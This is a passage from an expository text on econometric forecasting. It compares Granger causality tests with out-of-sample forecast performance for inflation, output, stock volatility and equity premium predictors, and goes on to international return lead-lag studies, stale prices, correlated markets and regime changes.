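Italian inflation is the main exception, with about twice as many lasting signals as expected by chance. But many of the predictors move together, so the results are not independent, and Stock and Watson thought the usual statistical test for a link between the two periods was inappropriate. All the comparisons also split the data at almost the same date, just as the US economy became less volatile. A different date might have shown more persistence.

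Some signals worked in both periods. The rate at which US factories used their capacity helped forecast US inflation. In Canada, Germany and the US, measures of how far industrial production or unemployment was from its trend did about as well as the inflation benchmark or better. More often, a signal helped in one period but not the other. The short-term interest rate cut the MSFE of French inflation forecasts by 32% in the first period but did poorly in the second. Commodity prices helped forecast US inflation only in the first period and Canadian inflation only in the second.

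### What the Granger test added

Stock and Watson also tested each predictor for Granger causality over the whole sample, using four lags and a horizon of one quarter. The result was significant at the 5% level for 40% of the inflation predictors and 44% of the output growth predictors. But in forecasts two quarters ahead, only 9% of the inflation predictors and 12% of the output growth predictors beat the benchmark in both periods.

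Estimation error would cause some of this gap even if the relations had been stable, so it is better to compare the predictors that passed the Granger test with the full set. The two groups had similar distributions of relative mean squared forecast error, and the predictors that passed were no more likely than the full set to beat the benchmark in both periods.

The term spread Granger-caused GDP growth at the 1% level in Canada, France, Germany and the US, but not even at the 10% level in Italy, Japan or the UK. In 1985–99, forecasts using the spread beat the benchmark only in Canada and Japan. The test results were therefore misleading about forecast performance in four of the seven countries (France, Germany, Japan and the US), even though the test sample included the years being forecast.

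A separate test checked whether the coefficients changed over time. It measures the evidence for a break at every date in the middle 70% of the sample and takes the largest value, with critical values that allow for this search. It rejected stability for 77% of the inflation relations and 66% of the output relations. For inflation, 32% of the relations were significant on both this test and the Granger test, compared with the 31% expected if the two results were unrelated. For output growth, 32% were significant on both, compared with an expected 29%. Passing the Granger test therefore gave almost no information about whether a relation was stable.

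The swings in relative MSFE might still have come from sampling noise. To check, Stock and Watson fitted a model with constant coefficients to each of the 788 combinations of country, predictor and target with complete data. They then drew from these models at random to generate 5,000 artificial histories, ran the same forecasting exercise on each, and recorded how much the relative MSFE changed between the periods.

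| Change in relative MSFE between periods | Actual data | Simulated stable relations |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Width of the range containing the middle half | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Width of the range containing the middle 80% | 1.00 | 0.27 |

The actual changes were about three to four times as spread out as the simulated ones. The simulation probably exaggerates the role of changing coefficients, because its shocks had constant variance, while US output and inflation became less volatile in the mid-1980s. Coefficient errors from noisy years make a forecast worse relative to the benchmark in a calm period, even if the true coefficients never change. However, the test for breaks allows for unequal error variance, and it also found instability in most relations. Averages of many such forecasts were much more reliable than the individual forecasts.

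### Stock market volatility

A signal can also fail to improve forecasts even when its relation with the target is real. Paye (2012), in *'Déjà vol'*, studied how well economic variables forecast US stock market volatility. He measured volatility by summing the squared daily returns on the S&P 500 over a month or quarter, then forecast its logarithm. His benchmark, which used past volatility, is hard to improve on. Volatility persists and tends to be high when the economy is weak, so last quarter's volatility already contains much of the information an economic variable could add.

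Several variables Granger-caused volatility in-sample, including the gap between commercial paper and Treasury bill rates, the default spread (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay), and the economy's ratio of investment to capital. Essentially the same variables passed the Clark-West test, an out-of-sample test of whether a variable contains information. Paye then used a test equivalent to Diebold and Mariano's to check whether the forecasts themselves were more accurate than the benchmark's. No single variable produced a statistically significant improvement, and a model with all of them sometimes did significantly worse.

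He also simulated a variable that did Granger-cause volatility, with a realistic strength and sample size, and the two tests disagreed in the same way. Estimation error was enough to explain the disagreement without any change in the relation. Simple averages of the individual forecasts often beat the benchmark, but only by a little.

The out-of-sample evidence for Granger causality was weaker in 1982–2010 than in 1972–2000, an equally long period that includes the volatile 1970s. For the more successful variables, the forecasting gains came mostly around the start of recessions, though the pattern differed from one variable to another. A forecaster who tested one of these signals during a long expansion could easily have concluded that it had stopped working.

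### Predicting stock returns

For stock returns, most researchers forecast the equity premium, the return on the stock market minus the short-term interest rate. The usual benchmark is the historical mean. By the early 2000s, many economists believed that dividends, interest rates and other variables could predict the premium. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested the main proposed predictors with the same methods on data up to 2005, including some annual series that began in 1872.

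Twelve of the individual predictors, including the ratio of dividends to share prices, were not significant even in-sample in the full annual data. Four individual predictors and one model that combined many variables were significant. The table shows their R², adjusted for the number of estimated coefficients.

| Predictor of the annual equity premium | In-sample R², full period | Out-of-sample R², full period | Out-of-sample R², last 30 years |
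|---|---|---|---|
| Book-to-market ratio (companies' accounting value relative to their share price) | 3.20% | −1.72% | −29.31% |
| Investment relative to capital | 6.63% | −1.77% | −18.02% |
| Net share issuance relative to market value | 8.15% | −5.07% | −8.63% |
| Share issues as a fraction of all securities issued | 9.15% | 2.04% | −15.33% |
| Many variables together | 13.81% | −139.03% | – |

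The combined model fitted past data best but forecast far worse than any of the others, as expected when estimating many coefficients from a few decades of annual data. Only the fourth predictor had a significantly positive out-of-sample result, and it too failed in the last 30 years. All four individual predictors did worse than the mean in those years, even with coefficients estimated from the full sample. Estimation error alone cannot explain that, because those coefficients drew on data that a forecaster at the time would not have had.

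To see when each signal predicted well, Welch and Goyal plotted, year by year, the benchmark's cumulative squared errors minus the signal's. The line rises when the signal predicts better than the benchmark. For many signals, much of the rise came in 1973–75, when the S&P 500 fell from 108 to 64 during an oil shock and recession, then recovered to 95. They cautioned against ignoring these years, since predicting a large shock is valuable, but none of the annual signals did well afterwards.

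The ratio of consumption to wealth appeared to forecast well until Welch and Goyal removed its look-ahead bias. Its annual out-of-sample R² was 16.78% when the coefficients used to construct the ratio were estimated from the full sample. When they re-estimated the coefficients each year from past data only, the R² fell to −4.33%.

Critics objected that out-of-sample tests have low power, the same argument Inoue and Kilian made about Granger tests. Welch and Goyal answered that low power would produce a different pattern. With an expanding window, a stable signal should do worst early, when its coefficient is poorly estimated, and better as data accumulate. But the signals they tested did well early and badly late.

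They also thought the out-of-sample test's power should be measured only for signals that had already passed the in-sample test. In simulations where the book-to-market relation was stable and had passed the in-sample test, the out-of-sample test was significant 67% of the time. A stable signal would still fail about one time in three, so the timing of the errors is better evidence than the failed test alone.

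### What a small gain is worth

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, argued that sensible investors would not have used the regressions without restrictions. In the early 1930s, for example, company earnings were high relative to share prices, which in theory implies high future returns. But the coefficient estimated from the short sample was negative, so the model forecast a negative equity premium and did badly. Campbell and Thompson set a coefficient to zero whenever it had the wrong sign and set the forecast to zero whenever it was negative. These restrictions never made a signal's forecasts worse and almost always improved them.

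For valuation ratios, they went further and used a formula with no fitted regression coefficients. If a company's dividends grow steadily, the expected return equals the dividend yield plus the growth rate, and growth depends on how much profit the company reinvests:

$$\text{expected return} = \frac{D}{P} + \left(1 - \frac{D}{E}\right) \times ROE$$

In the formula, D is dividends, P is the share price, E is earnings and ROE is profit relative to the accounting value of shareholders' equity. Across the valuation ratios tested, monthly out-of-sample R² ranged from −0.66% to 0.32% for unrestricted regressions and from 0.24% to 0.97% with the coefficients fixed in advance. The formula is too simple to be true, but it avoids the error of estimating a regression coefficient, which in these data reduced accuracy more than the formula's simplification did.

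An R² below 1% sounds useless, so Campbell and Thompson worked out what it would be worth to an investor. Suppose the return above the risk-free rate is

$$r_{t+1} = \mu + x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

where μ is the average, $x_t$ is the predictable part with a mean of zero, and ε is noise. The investor cares about the mean and variance of the portfolio return and has risk aversion γ. Without the signal, the best choice is to invest the same fraction in stocks every month, which earns an average excess return of $S^2/\gamma$, where S is the Sharpe ratio. With the signal, the investor holds more stocks when $x_t$ is high and earns

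$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\frac{S^2 + R^2}{1 - R^2}$$

When R² and the squared Sharpe ratio, S², are both small, the proportional increase in average excess return is about $R^2/S^2$, so an R² has to be judged against S². Since 1871, the monthly Sharpe ratio of US stocks has been 0.108, which gives a square of about 1.2%. The ratio of ten-year average earnings to share price, with both sign restrictions, had a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.43%. Dividing 0.43 by 1.2 gives a 36% higher average excess return, or about 1.7 percentage points a year for an investor with a risk aversion of 3.

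The investor earns part of this by taking more risk. Campbell and Thompson therefore calculated how large an annual fee an investor would pay for the signal, with stock holdings limited to between 0% and 150% of wealth. Gains of half a percentage point a year were common, before trading costs. The signals were weakest in 1980–2005, but in monthly data, forecasts from earnings-based ratios still beat the historical mean then.

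Welch and Goyal replied to an earlier draft in their own article. They accepted the limits on forecasts and agreed that a small improvement can be valuable to a risk-averse investor. But they found that even with those limits, the five most promising monthly signals all had negative out-of-sample R² over the last 30 years, between −0.41% and −1.09%. For the term spread, about half of the apparent benefit to an investor came from holding a lot of stocks while stocks did well. A model that used consumption, wealth and income was worth 0.06% a month if the data were available immediately but lost 0.12% a month with a one-month delay, and the official figures come out one to two months late. They also pointed out that an investor would have had to know beforehand which signals would last.

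The two sets of results are compatible because the valuation forecasts that did best after 1980 took their coefficients from theory, whereas Welch and Goyal tested coefficients estimated from past returns. It is unclear whether an investor in 1980 would have chosen the theory-based formula. Campbell and Thompson say they kept their methods simple to avoid the suspicion that they had tried many and reported only the best, but they still had the whole century's data when they wrote.

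They also disagree about what 30 years of poor forecasts prove. Campbell and Thompson, in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, an earlier version of their article, found that a variable with a genuine and stable relation to returns is quite likely to forecast badly for a long time. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a signal explains 0.5% of the variance of monthly returns and the forecaster knows the exact coefficient. Over 360 months, the signal would reduce total squared error by an average of 1.8 times the monthly variance of returns, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 times that variance. With normally distributed returns, it would forecast worse than the mean in about one 30-year period in four, and having to estimate the coefficient would make this more likely.

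Thirty years of poor forecasts are weak evidence against any one signal. The failure of nearly all the signals at once is stronger evidence, though not as strong as it seems, because they were all forecasting the same returns.

### Newer predictors, with data to 2021

Researchers kept proposing predictors after this dispute. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) tested 29 variables from 26 later papers, along with the original 17, using data up to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest performed poorly out-of-sample. A small number of variables still did reasonably well both in-sample and out-of-sample.

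The samples include the years in which the original researchers found each variable, so the test is lenient. A variable may pass partly because of its results in those years, which makes failures more informative than passes.

An earlier version with data to 2020, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, concluded that most of the variables had already lost their support. Welch's summary table for that version lists each variable's coefficient in the two halves of its sample, which should be similar if the relation is stable. A few pass all the checks:

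| Predictor | In-sample t-statistic | Coefficient, first half → second half | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accruals, the part of company profits not yet received in cash (annual) | 2.98 | 4.70 → 7.16 | 16.68% |
| Growth in consumer spending (annual) | −3.40 | −6.02 → −4.48 | 4.86% |
| Investment relative to capital (quarterly) | −3.42 | −2.17 → −0.93 | 2.26% |
| Treasury bill rate (monthly) | −1.71 | −0.50 → −0.26 | 0.14% |

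Some variables passed the in-sample test but forecast badly out of sample. One variable from a 2013 paper by Kelly and Pruitt had a t-statistic of 3.44 and an out-of-sample R² of −2.21%. The fraction of new securities that companies issue as shares was the only individual annual predictor with a significant out-of-sample result in the 2007 study, but it now had a negative out-of-sample R² in both of its annual tests. In one of them, its coefficient changed sign between the two halves of the sample. The investment-capital ratio improved from a negative result in the older annual forecasts to a positive one in the newer quarterly forecasts.

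The result for accruals, an annual R² of 16.68%, is surprisingly strong. Under Campbell and Thompson's formula, with their squared annual Sharpe ratio of 11.8%, an R² that high would nearly triple an investor's average excess return. They warned that regressions with large R² values would be "too profitable to believe". Accruals also passed a second annual test in the table, with an out-of-sample R² of 12.49%. But annual data add only one observation a year, so it will take a long time to find out whether the relation lasts.

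## How the signals perform in other countries and markets

A forecaster who applies a signal to a new market can refit the coefficient there or keep the old one. Refitting tests only whether the same kind of relation exists in the new market, while keeping the old coefficient also tests whether it is about the right size.

A borrowed coefficient that is too small does less harm than one that is too large. If the true coefficient in the new market is b and the forecaster uses c, the forecast gets a share $c(2b-c)/b^2$ of the gain available from the correct one, by the formula given earlier for outdated coefficients. If the Dutch and Japanese coefficients of Rapach and colleagues, 0.32 and 0.11, were exact, Dutch forecasts made with the Japanese coefficient would get 57% of the possible gain. Japanese forecasts made with the Dutch coefficient would be worse than forecasts that ignored the US,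 by about 2.6 times the gain from the correct coefficient.

The studies below all refit their models to each country's data, as Stock and Watson did for their seven countries. Two also estimate a single coefficient for many countries at once, which is somewhere between refitting a model and applying it unchanged to a new country.

### Lagged US returns in ten other countries

Rapach and colleagues ran a Granger regression for every ordered pair of their 11 countries, 110 in all. The coefficient on the other country's lagged return was positive in 98 of them and significant at the 10% level in 48. Lagged US returns were the strongest predictor, with an average coefficient of 0.19 across the other ten countries. Only Italian and Swedish returns helped predict US returns, and both coefficients were below 0.10.

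The out-of-sample test covered each month from 1985 to 2010. It used an expanding window that began with data from February 1980 to December 1984, and the benchmark was the historical mean. The table shows results with a separate coefficient for each country and with one common coefficient for all ten. The last two columns come from Siliverstovs, who reproduced the separate-coefficient results exactly and then split them into US recessions and expansions.

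| Country | Out-of-sample R², own coefficient | Out-of-sample R², common coefficient | Own coefficient, US recessions | Own coefficient, US expansions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | −0.69% | 0.50% | 11.0% | −3.1% |
| Canada | 1.30% | 1.86% | 12.9% | −1.7% |
| France | 1.52% | 1.91% | 6.2% | 0.3% |
| Germany | 1.57% | 1.98% | 6.8% | −0.1% |
| Italy | 0.92% | 1.54% | 6.7% | −0.5% |
| Japan | 0.82% | 1.30% | 4.3% | −0.5% |
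| Netherlands | 3.81% | 3.88% | 13.2% | 0.6% |
| Sweden | 2.90% | 2.76% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Switzerland | 2.64% | 2.95% | 11.9% | 0.5% |
| United Kingdom | 0.28% | 0.43% | 5.7% | −1.0% |
| Average | 1.51% | 1.91% | 8.9% | −0.5% |

With separate coefficients, the forecasts beat the historical mean in nine countries. The Clark-West statistic was also significant in nine countries, but not all the same ones. It was significant in Australia, where the forecasts were worse than the historical mean, but not in the UK, where they were slightly better. US returns generally still helped when Rapach and colleagues used a benchmark based on the country's own lagged return, and when they used one based on its interest rate and dividend yield.

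The common coefficient improved the forecasts in nine of the ten countries, even though the true coefficients probably differ. Pooling ten countries' data gives a less noisy estimate than using one country's, and the first forecasts were based on less than five years of data. The pool includes each country's own history, and each country keeps its own average return, so this does not fully test whether the signal carries over unchanged to a new country. A stricter test would estimate the coefficient from nine countries and forecast the tenth.

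### Why other markets might lag the US

Rapach and colleagues explain the lead by the slow spread of news. In their model, the return in country i depends on US return shocks from this month and last month:

$$r_{i,t+1} = \text{expected return} + \theta\lambda\,u_{t+1} + (1-\theta)\lambda\,u_t + \text{local shock}$$

Here $u_t$ is the US shock in month t, λ is its total effect on country i, and θ is the share of that effect that arrives in the same month. The coefficient on last month's US return is $(1-\theta)\lambda$. If θ is 1, prices abroad adjust at once, and last month's US return doesn't help forecast returns there. Across the ten countries, the common estimates were 0.90 for λ and 0.86 for θ, so about 14% of the effect arrived a month late. That implies a coefficient of about 0.12, or roughly 70% of the 0.17 from the Granger regressions with a common coefficient.

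The proposed reason is that the US has the largest stock market and economy and trades heavily with many of the other countries, so investors with limited attention look there first. But Swedish returns predicted returns in nine of the other ten countries and Swiss returns in seven, and neither market is large. Rapach and colleagues suggest that a few big companies dominate both markets, and that big companies' share prices reflect news faster. The ten largest firms made up 52% of the Swedish market's value and 68% of the Swiss in 2002–04. This explanation is plausible, but they credit an anonymous referee with the idea, so it came after the result it explains. They also accept that compensation for risk could explain some of the predictability.

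The results also depend on the currency used to measure returns. The main tests use returns in each country's own currency, which are close to what a foreign investor earns after hedging the exchange rate. When all returns were measured in US dollars, lagged US returns significantly predicted returns only in Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK.

### Recessions and newer data

Most of the forecasts' gain over the historical mean comes from the three US recessions between 1985 and 2010, which cover only about 34 of the 312 forecast months. In expansions the forecasts were worse than the historical mean in six countries, and the Clark-West statistic was significant only for Sweden and Switzerland. Siliverstovs concluded that the original evidence was fragile. An investor could not have used the signal only in recessions, because the official dates come out months after a recession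 has begun.

Aye, Balcilar and Gupta (2017), in *International stock return predictability: Is the role of U.S. time-varying?*, extended the data to the end of 2014 and found several structural breaks in the relation. US returns had significant predictive power for every country, but only in some periods, and the authors warned against treating the relation as permanent. The added years are a weak test of the recession pattern because the US had no recession between 2011 and 2014.

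Monteiro, Silva and Sebastião (2023), in *Industry return lead-lag relationships between the US and other major countries*, used weekly returns from January 1973 to May 2021 for industries in the US and six other large economies. Returns in US industries Granger-caused returns in most of the foreign industries, while foreign industries had little power to predict American ones. The strongest leaders were basic materials and energy, which supply firms later in the production chain. The lead was again stronger in US recessions, when markets move together more closely. Volatility in US industries predicted volatility abroad more than the reverse. The paper also reports large, statistically significant risk-adjusted profits from buying the industries with high forecast returns and selling those with low ones.

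The US lead has therefore appeared in data that end a decade after Rapach and colleagues' sample. But a sample that starts in 1973 could give a significant result even if the relation had weakened after 2010, for the reason Clark and McCracken gave. The data do not show whether a forecaster who began using the signal in 2011 would have gained from it.

### Eighty-one stock markets

Hollstein, Prokopczuk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the equity premium around the globe*, collected monthly returns for 81 countries through December 2015, with some series starting in January 1871. They sorted the countries into developed, emerging and frontier markets, which are the smallest and least developed. Their 11 predictors included valuation ratios, interest rates, inflation, unemployment and three technical signals based only on the market's past prices. They refitted each model for each country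 on a rolling 20-year window and forecast the next month's dollar return. Only 57 countries had enough data for this test.

The table shows the average out-of-sample R² against the historical mean and, in brackets, the share of countries where the gain was significant. Not every country has data for every predictor.

| Signal | Developed | Emerging | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices relative to company earnings | −0.90% (0%) | −0.50% (11%) | −0.73% (0%) |
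| Short-term interest rate relative to its average over the past year | −0.04% (22%) | −0.46% (29%) | 0.53% (29%) |
| Whether the share index is above its 12-month average | 0.66% (65%) | 0.59% (68%) | 2.38% (87%) |
| Average of the forecasts from all predictors | 0.91% (70%) | 0.72% (47%) | 2.67% (60%) |

Most economic variables forecast worse than the historical mean in developed markets, as they did in the US studies. The technical signals did much better, but they use only the target's own past, so their success does not show Granger causality from another series. Hollstein and colleagues tested a benchmark based on each market's own lagged returns, and it also forecast worse than the historical mean.

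The gains had modest value for an investor. For someone with a risk aversion of 3, forecasts based on the 12-month average were worth 0.64 percentage points a year in developed markets, 0.47 in emerging markets and 1.12 in frontier markets, before trading costs. The averaged forecasts had the best R² in the table but were worth only 0.04 to 0.10 points. They stay close to the historical mean, which avoids large errors but gives the investor little reason to change the portfolio.

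Hollstein and colleagues reran all their tests on data from 1990 onwards and judged the results very similar overall. In developed markets, though, the averaged forecast's R² fell from 0.91% to 0.10%, and the share of countries with a significant gain fell from 70% to 13%. Part of this drop may come from noisier estimates, because they shortened the estimation window to ten years. When they gave volatile months less weight in estimation, the averaged forecast's R² in developed markets was 0.98% for the same period. The evidence for recent predictability in these markets depends heavily on the estimation method. In frontier markets, the gain remained with either method.

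To test whether inefficient markets are easier to predict, Hollstein and colleagues divided each group of countries into thirds, again using data from 1990. Among frontier markets, the typical R² was 4.4% in the third with the smallest stock markets and 1.2% in the third with the largest. The gap was smaller among emerging markets, at 2.4% against 1.5%, and there was none among developed markets. Poorer emerging markets were also more predictable than richer ones. Results for openness to foreign capital were mixed, and in developed and frontier markets the more open countries were more predictable. They concluded that inefficiency matters a good deal, but that expected returns probably also change over time for rational reasons.

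#### Returns from other groups of markets

The same study tested whether last month's average return in one group of markets predicts returns in each country, much as Rapach and colleagues did with US returns. The developed-market average was a significant in-sample predictor in 79% of emerging markets, but its out-of-sample R² in those markets averaged −1.01%. Forecasts did best when the average came from the country's own group, with an R² of 0.67% for developed, 0.60% for emerging and 2.49% for frontier markets. However, these regressions left out the country's own lagged return, and a group average can act as a proxy for it. Monthly returns in frontier markets had an average correlation of 0.21 with the previous month's, so some of the 2.49% may come from the country's own past returns.

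#### A common coefficient for each group

Hollstein and colleagues also estimated a common coefficient for each predictor across countries. This worsened the in-sample fit for most predictors but improved the out-of-sample forecasts. In developed markets, the R² rose from −0.95% to 0.63% for the dividend yield and from −0.90% to 0.25% for the price-earnings ratio. The two figures in each pair are not strictly comparable, because one is an average over countries and the other covers all the forecasts together. Pooling worked better within a group of similar markets than across all 81 countries. As with Rapach and colleagues' results, the gain from reducing estimation error seems to have exceeded the harm from ignoring real differences between countries.

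### Leads that come from trading hours

One market can appear to lead another even when both react to news immediately. Suppose a month has 21 trading days and Tokyo responds to each day's US news as soon as it opens the next morning. News from the last US trading day of March then affects the US return for March and the Japanese return for April. If Japanese returns consisted only of US news, the correlation between one month's US return and the next month's Japanese return would be 1/21, or about 0.05. In weekly data the correlation would be 1/5, and in daily data it would be 1, so the US return would appear to predict the next Japanese return perfectly.

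Rapach and colleagues removed this effect by leaving out the last trading day of the month from the leader's return whenever the follower's market closes earlier. Tokyo and Sydney close at 1 a.m. New York time, most European exchanges at 11:30 a.m. and New York at 4 p.m., so the adjustment applies to US returns as a predictor everywhere except Canada. The results were very similar without the adjustment, as one would expect. Rapach and colleagues estimated that a US shock of one percentage point moves Japanese returns by 0.65 points in total, so the missing day would add only about 0.03 or 0.04 to the Japanese coefficient, compared with the estimate of 0.11.

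At higher frequencies, the same correction can decide the result. Monteiro and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Copeland and Copeland, which found that the US led European and Asian markets by only one day. Different closing times alone would produce a one-day lead. Traders in Tokyo could make little use of such a lead, because the futures prices that Becker and colleagues studied there had mostly moved by the time the market opened.

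### Leads that come from stale prices

Stale prices, the probable cause of the false lead in Tokyo's opening index, can also make one index seem to follow another. Andrew Lo and Craig MacKinlay found in 1990 that returns on large US companies' shares lead returns on small companies' shares, and small companies' shares usually trade less often. They also analysed how missing trades distort measured returns, and a simple version of their model shows the effect. Suppose that in each period a random fraction p of the stocks in an index does not trade, and that the index keeps using their last prices. If $f_t$ is the news in period t and the index contains many stocks, the measured return is

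$$y_t = (1-p)\,f_t + p\,y_{t-1}$$

The stocks that trade reflect the news at once, and the rest catch up later. If another index responds to the same news and its stocks always trade, its return is $x_t = f_t$. Regressing $y_{t+1}$ on $x_t$ alone then gives a coefficient of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 when a fifth of the first index's stocks do not trade. This looks like news spreading slowly, even though every trader reacted immediately.

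Adding the follower's own lagged return removes the false lead in this model, because $y_{t+1}$ depends on past news only through $y_t$. The protection is incomplete if the index mixes stocks that trade often with stocks that rarely trade, since one lag of the index no longer captures all the delayed news. More lags help, and there are other checks:

- Use futures on the index, which have a current price even when some of the stocks do not trade. In 2002, Ahn and colleagues compared index and futures returns for this reason.
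- Leave a gap between the end of the leader's return and the start of the follower's, long enough for most stocks to have traded.
- Simulate trades only at prices that a buyer could have obtained.

Stale prices matter less over longer periods. In the model, the correlation between one period's return and the next equals p, the share of the index that does not trade in a period. A monthly correlation of 0.13, the average in Hollstein and colleagues' developed markets, would therefore require 13% of the index to go a month without trading. That is not believable for large exchanges, though it might be for some frontier markets. In *Internet Appendix for "International Stock Return Predictability"*, Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2012) concluded that stale prices played a minimal role in their monthly data.

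### Returns and trading volume in three markets

The same relation can also be detectable in one country and not in another for a reason unrelated to closing times. Hui, Liu and Song (2025), in *Deep learning based doubly robust test for Granger causality*, tested whether daily returns predict changes in trading volume within the S&P 500, the CSI 300 index of Chinese stocks, and the Nikkei 225. Their test can detect nonlinear relations because it uses two neural networks. One predicts volume changes from their own past, and the other estimates the distribution of past returns given past volume. The test then checks whether the errors in predicting volume are related to the part of past returns that past volume does not explain. The test's bias depends on the product of the two networks' errors, so it stays small even if each network is only moderately accurate.

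They fitted the networks separately for each index in three overlapping three-year periods between September 2019 and September 2024, with one to ten lags.

| Index | 2019–22 | 2020–23 | 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | Returns predict volume at every lag length | Only with four or more lags | At every lag length |
| CSI 300 | No relation found | Only with seven or more lags | With two or more lags |
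| Nikkei 225 | No relation found | No relation found | No relation found |

Volume predicted returns only in the CSI 300 and only in 2021–24, so it would have been of little use to a trader trying to forecast prices.

Returns in Tokyo may still influence later volume, despite the Japanese result. Each period has about 750 days, and in Hui and colleagues' simulations with five lags, the test missed some real relations more than half the time with 500 observations and about a quarter of the time with 1,000. Neighbouring periods share two years of data, so the three failures in Japan are much weaker evidence than three independent ones would be. The tests are in-sample, so they do not show whether a forecast of S&P 500 volume would have improved.

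### Why many markets are not many tests

A short formula shows how much evidence is lost when markets rise and fall together. Suppose that each of N markets gives an estimate of the signal's average gain with variance $\sigma^2$, and that every pair of estimates has correlation r. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\bigl[1+(N-1)r\bigr]$$

With independent markets it would be $\sigma^2/N$. The correlated markets are therefore as informative as this number of independent ones:

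$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

For 20 markets with r = 0.6, the effective number is 20/12.4, or about 1.6. Adding more markets barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.67 here. Even 81 markets with that correlation would count as 1.65. At r = 0.2, they would count as about 4.8. The less developed countries in Hollstein and colleagues' data are therefore valuable, because their markets are only weakly correlated with those of rich countries.

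The relevant r is the correlation between the forecast gains, which depends on both the signals and the returns. If every country uses the same signal, such as last month's US return, the noise in the gains is about as correlated as the countries' returns. If each country has its own signal, r is roughly the correlation of the signals times the correlation of the returns. If those are 0.3 and 0.6, r is about 0.18, and 20 markets count as about 4.5 independent ones.

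Resampling whole months allows for this because it keeps all countries' returns for a given month together. Rapach and colleagues used this method to find how large the best of their ten Clark-West statistics would be if no country were predictable. It would exceed 2.49 only 1% of the time, and the Dutch statistic was 2.62. For normally distributed statistics, the 1% threshold is 2.33 for a single test and 3.09 for the best of ten independent tests. The Clark-West statistic is only approximately normal, but the comparison suggests that the ten countries behaved more like one or two independent tests than ten.

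Correlation over time weakens the evidence further. Most of the gain from US returns came from three recessions, which affected all ten countries' forecasts in the same months. The sample for testing whether the signal works in recessions is therefore closer to three events than to ten countries or 312 months.

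## How regime changes break or hide a Granger relation

A regime change is a lasting or recurring change in how series behave or relate to each other. The US term spread's decline as a predictor after 1984 was probably one, and the stronger lead of US stocks in recessions is another. Regime changes can make a useful signal harmful, hide a real relation from a full-sample test, or make unrelated series look related.

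### A coefficient that changes sign

In the earlier model, Y depends on the previous value of X and on noise, and X and the noise each have a variance of 1. Suppose the coefficient on X is 0.3 for the first 500 observations and −0.3 for the next 500. A Granger test on either half has an expected t-statistic of about 6.7 in absolute value, which is very strong evidence of a Granger relation. On the full sample the two halves cancel, so the estimated coefficient is close to zero and the test detects a relation only slightly more often than its 5% false-alarm rate.

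If a forecaster estimated the coefficient on the first half and kept using it, the coefficient would be off by 0.6 in the second half. The MSFE there would be 1 + 0.6² = 1.36, compared with 1.09 for a forecaster who ignored X and 1.00 for one who knew the new coefficient.

Re-estimating helps slowly. With an expanding window, the estimate stays positive until the last observation, so the forecasts are worse than forecasts that ignore X throughout the second half. With a rolling window of 100, the estimate has the wrong sign for about 50 observations after the break. The later gains take about 150 observations to offset the earlier losses, which is seven months of trading days or 37 years of quarterly data.

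In the case that Inoue and Kilian called a curiosity, the coefficient reversed at the midpoint of the sample, but a reversal elsewhere can also hide the relation. Rossi and Wang give an example in which the coefficient is 2/3 for the first third of the sample and −1/3 afterwards, so its weighted average is exactly zero. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence in real data, but partial cancellation can hide the relation nearly as well. If the coefficient in the 1,000 observations went from 0.3 to −0.2 halfway through, the full-sample t-statistic would average only about 1.6.

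### What can change

The next table shows what happens when a forecaster keeps using a coefficient of 0.3 after one feature of the model changes. The benchmark ignores X.

| Change | Benchmark MSFE | MSFE with the signal | Relative MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Coefficient falls to −0.3 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 1.25 |
| Coefficient falls to 0.15 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Coefficient rises to 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
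| Variance of X rises to 4 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Variance of X falls to 0.25 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Variance of the noise rises to 4 | 4.09 | 4.00 | 0.98 |

The coefficient is the same in the last three rows, but X's usefulness for forecasting Y changes. When X varies little, it explains little of the movement in Y, and when Y is noisy, the noise makes the effect of X harder to detect.

The table assumes that the forecaster started with the right coefficient. If the forecaster instead estimated it from 100 observations with a noise variance of 10, the estimate would have a variance of 0.1. If the noise variance then drops to 1, estimation error adds 0.1 to the MSFE, which is more than the 0.09 reduction the signal could provide.

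Sometimes the coefficient on X changes even though nothing about Y does. In the earlier hidden-driver example, the extra noise in X cuts the best coefficient on X from 1/2 to 1/4.

A change in policy can have the same effect. Suppose that strong demand raises next quarter's inflation and that a higher interest rate lowers it:

$$\text{inflation}_t = 0.5\,\text{demand}_{t-1} - 0.5\,\text{rate}_{t-1} + e_t$$

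If the central bank ignores demand, demand predicts inflation with a coefficient of 0.5. If the bank starts to raise the interest rate one for one with demand, the two effects cancel and the coefficient on demand is zero. Demand still pushes inflation up as much as before, but a Granger test on data from the new regime would not detect the effect.

This is a case of the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people adapt their decisions to policy, so that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". Rossi (2019), in *Forecasting in the presence of instabilities*, adds that a policy designed to remove predictable movements in a variable can make that variable unpredictable.

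### Coefficient breaks and forecast failures

Rossi uses four small examples to argue that a break in a model's coefficients is neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. Two of the examples hold the coefficient constant and let the variance of X or of the noise change, as in the last rows of the table.

In the other two, the coefficient changes but forecast performance stays the same. In the simpler one, the forecaster always predicts zero, so the expected squared error (MSFE) is the noise variance plus $b^2\,\mathrm{var}(X)$. With $\mathrm{var}(X) = 1$, if $b$ falls from 0.3 to 0 while the noise variance rises from 1 to 1.09, the MSFE stays at 1.09, so the forecaster can't see from it that X has lost all its predictive power.

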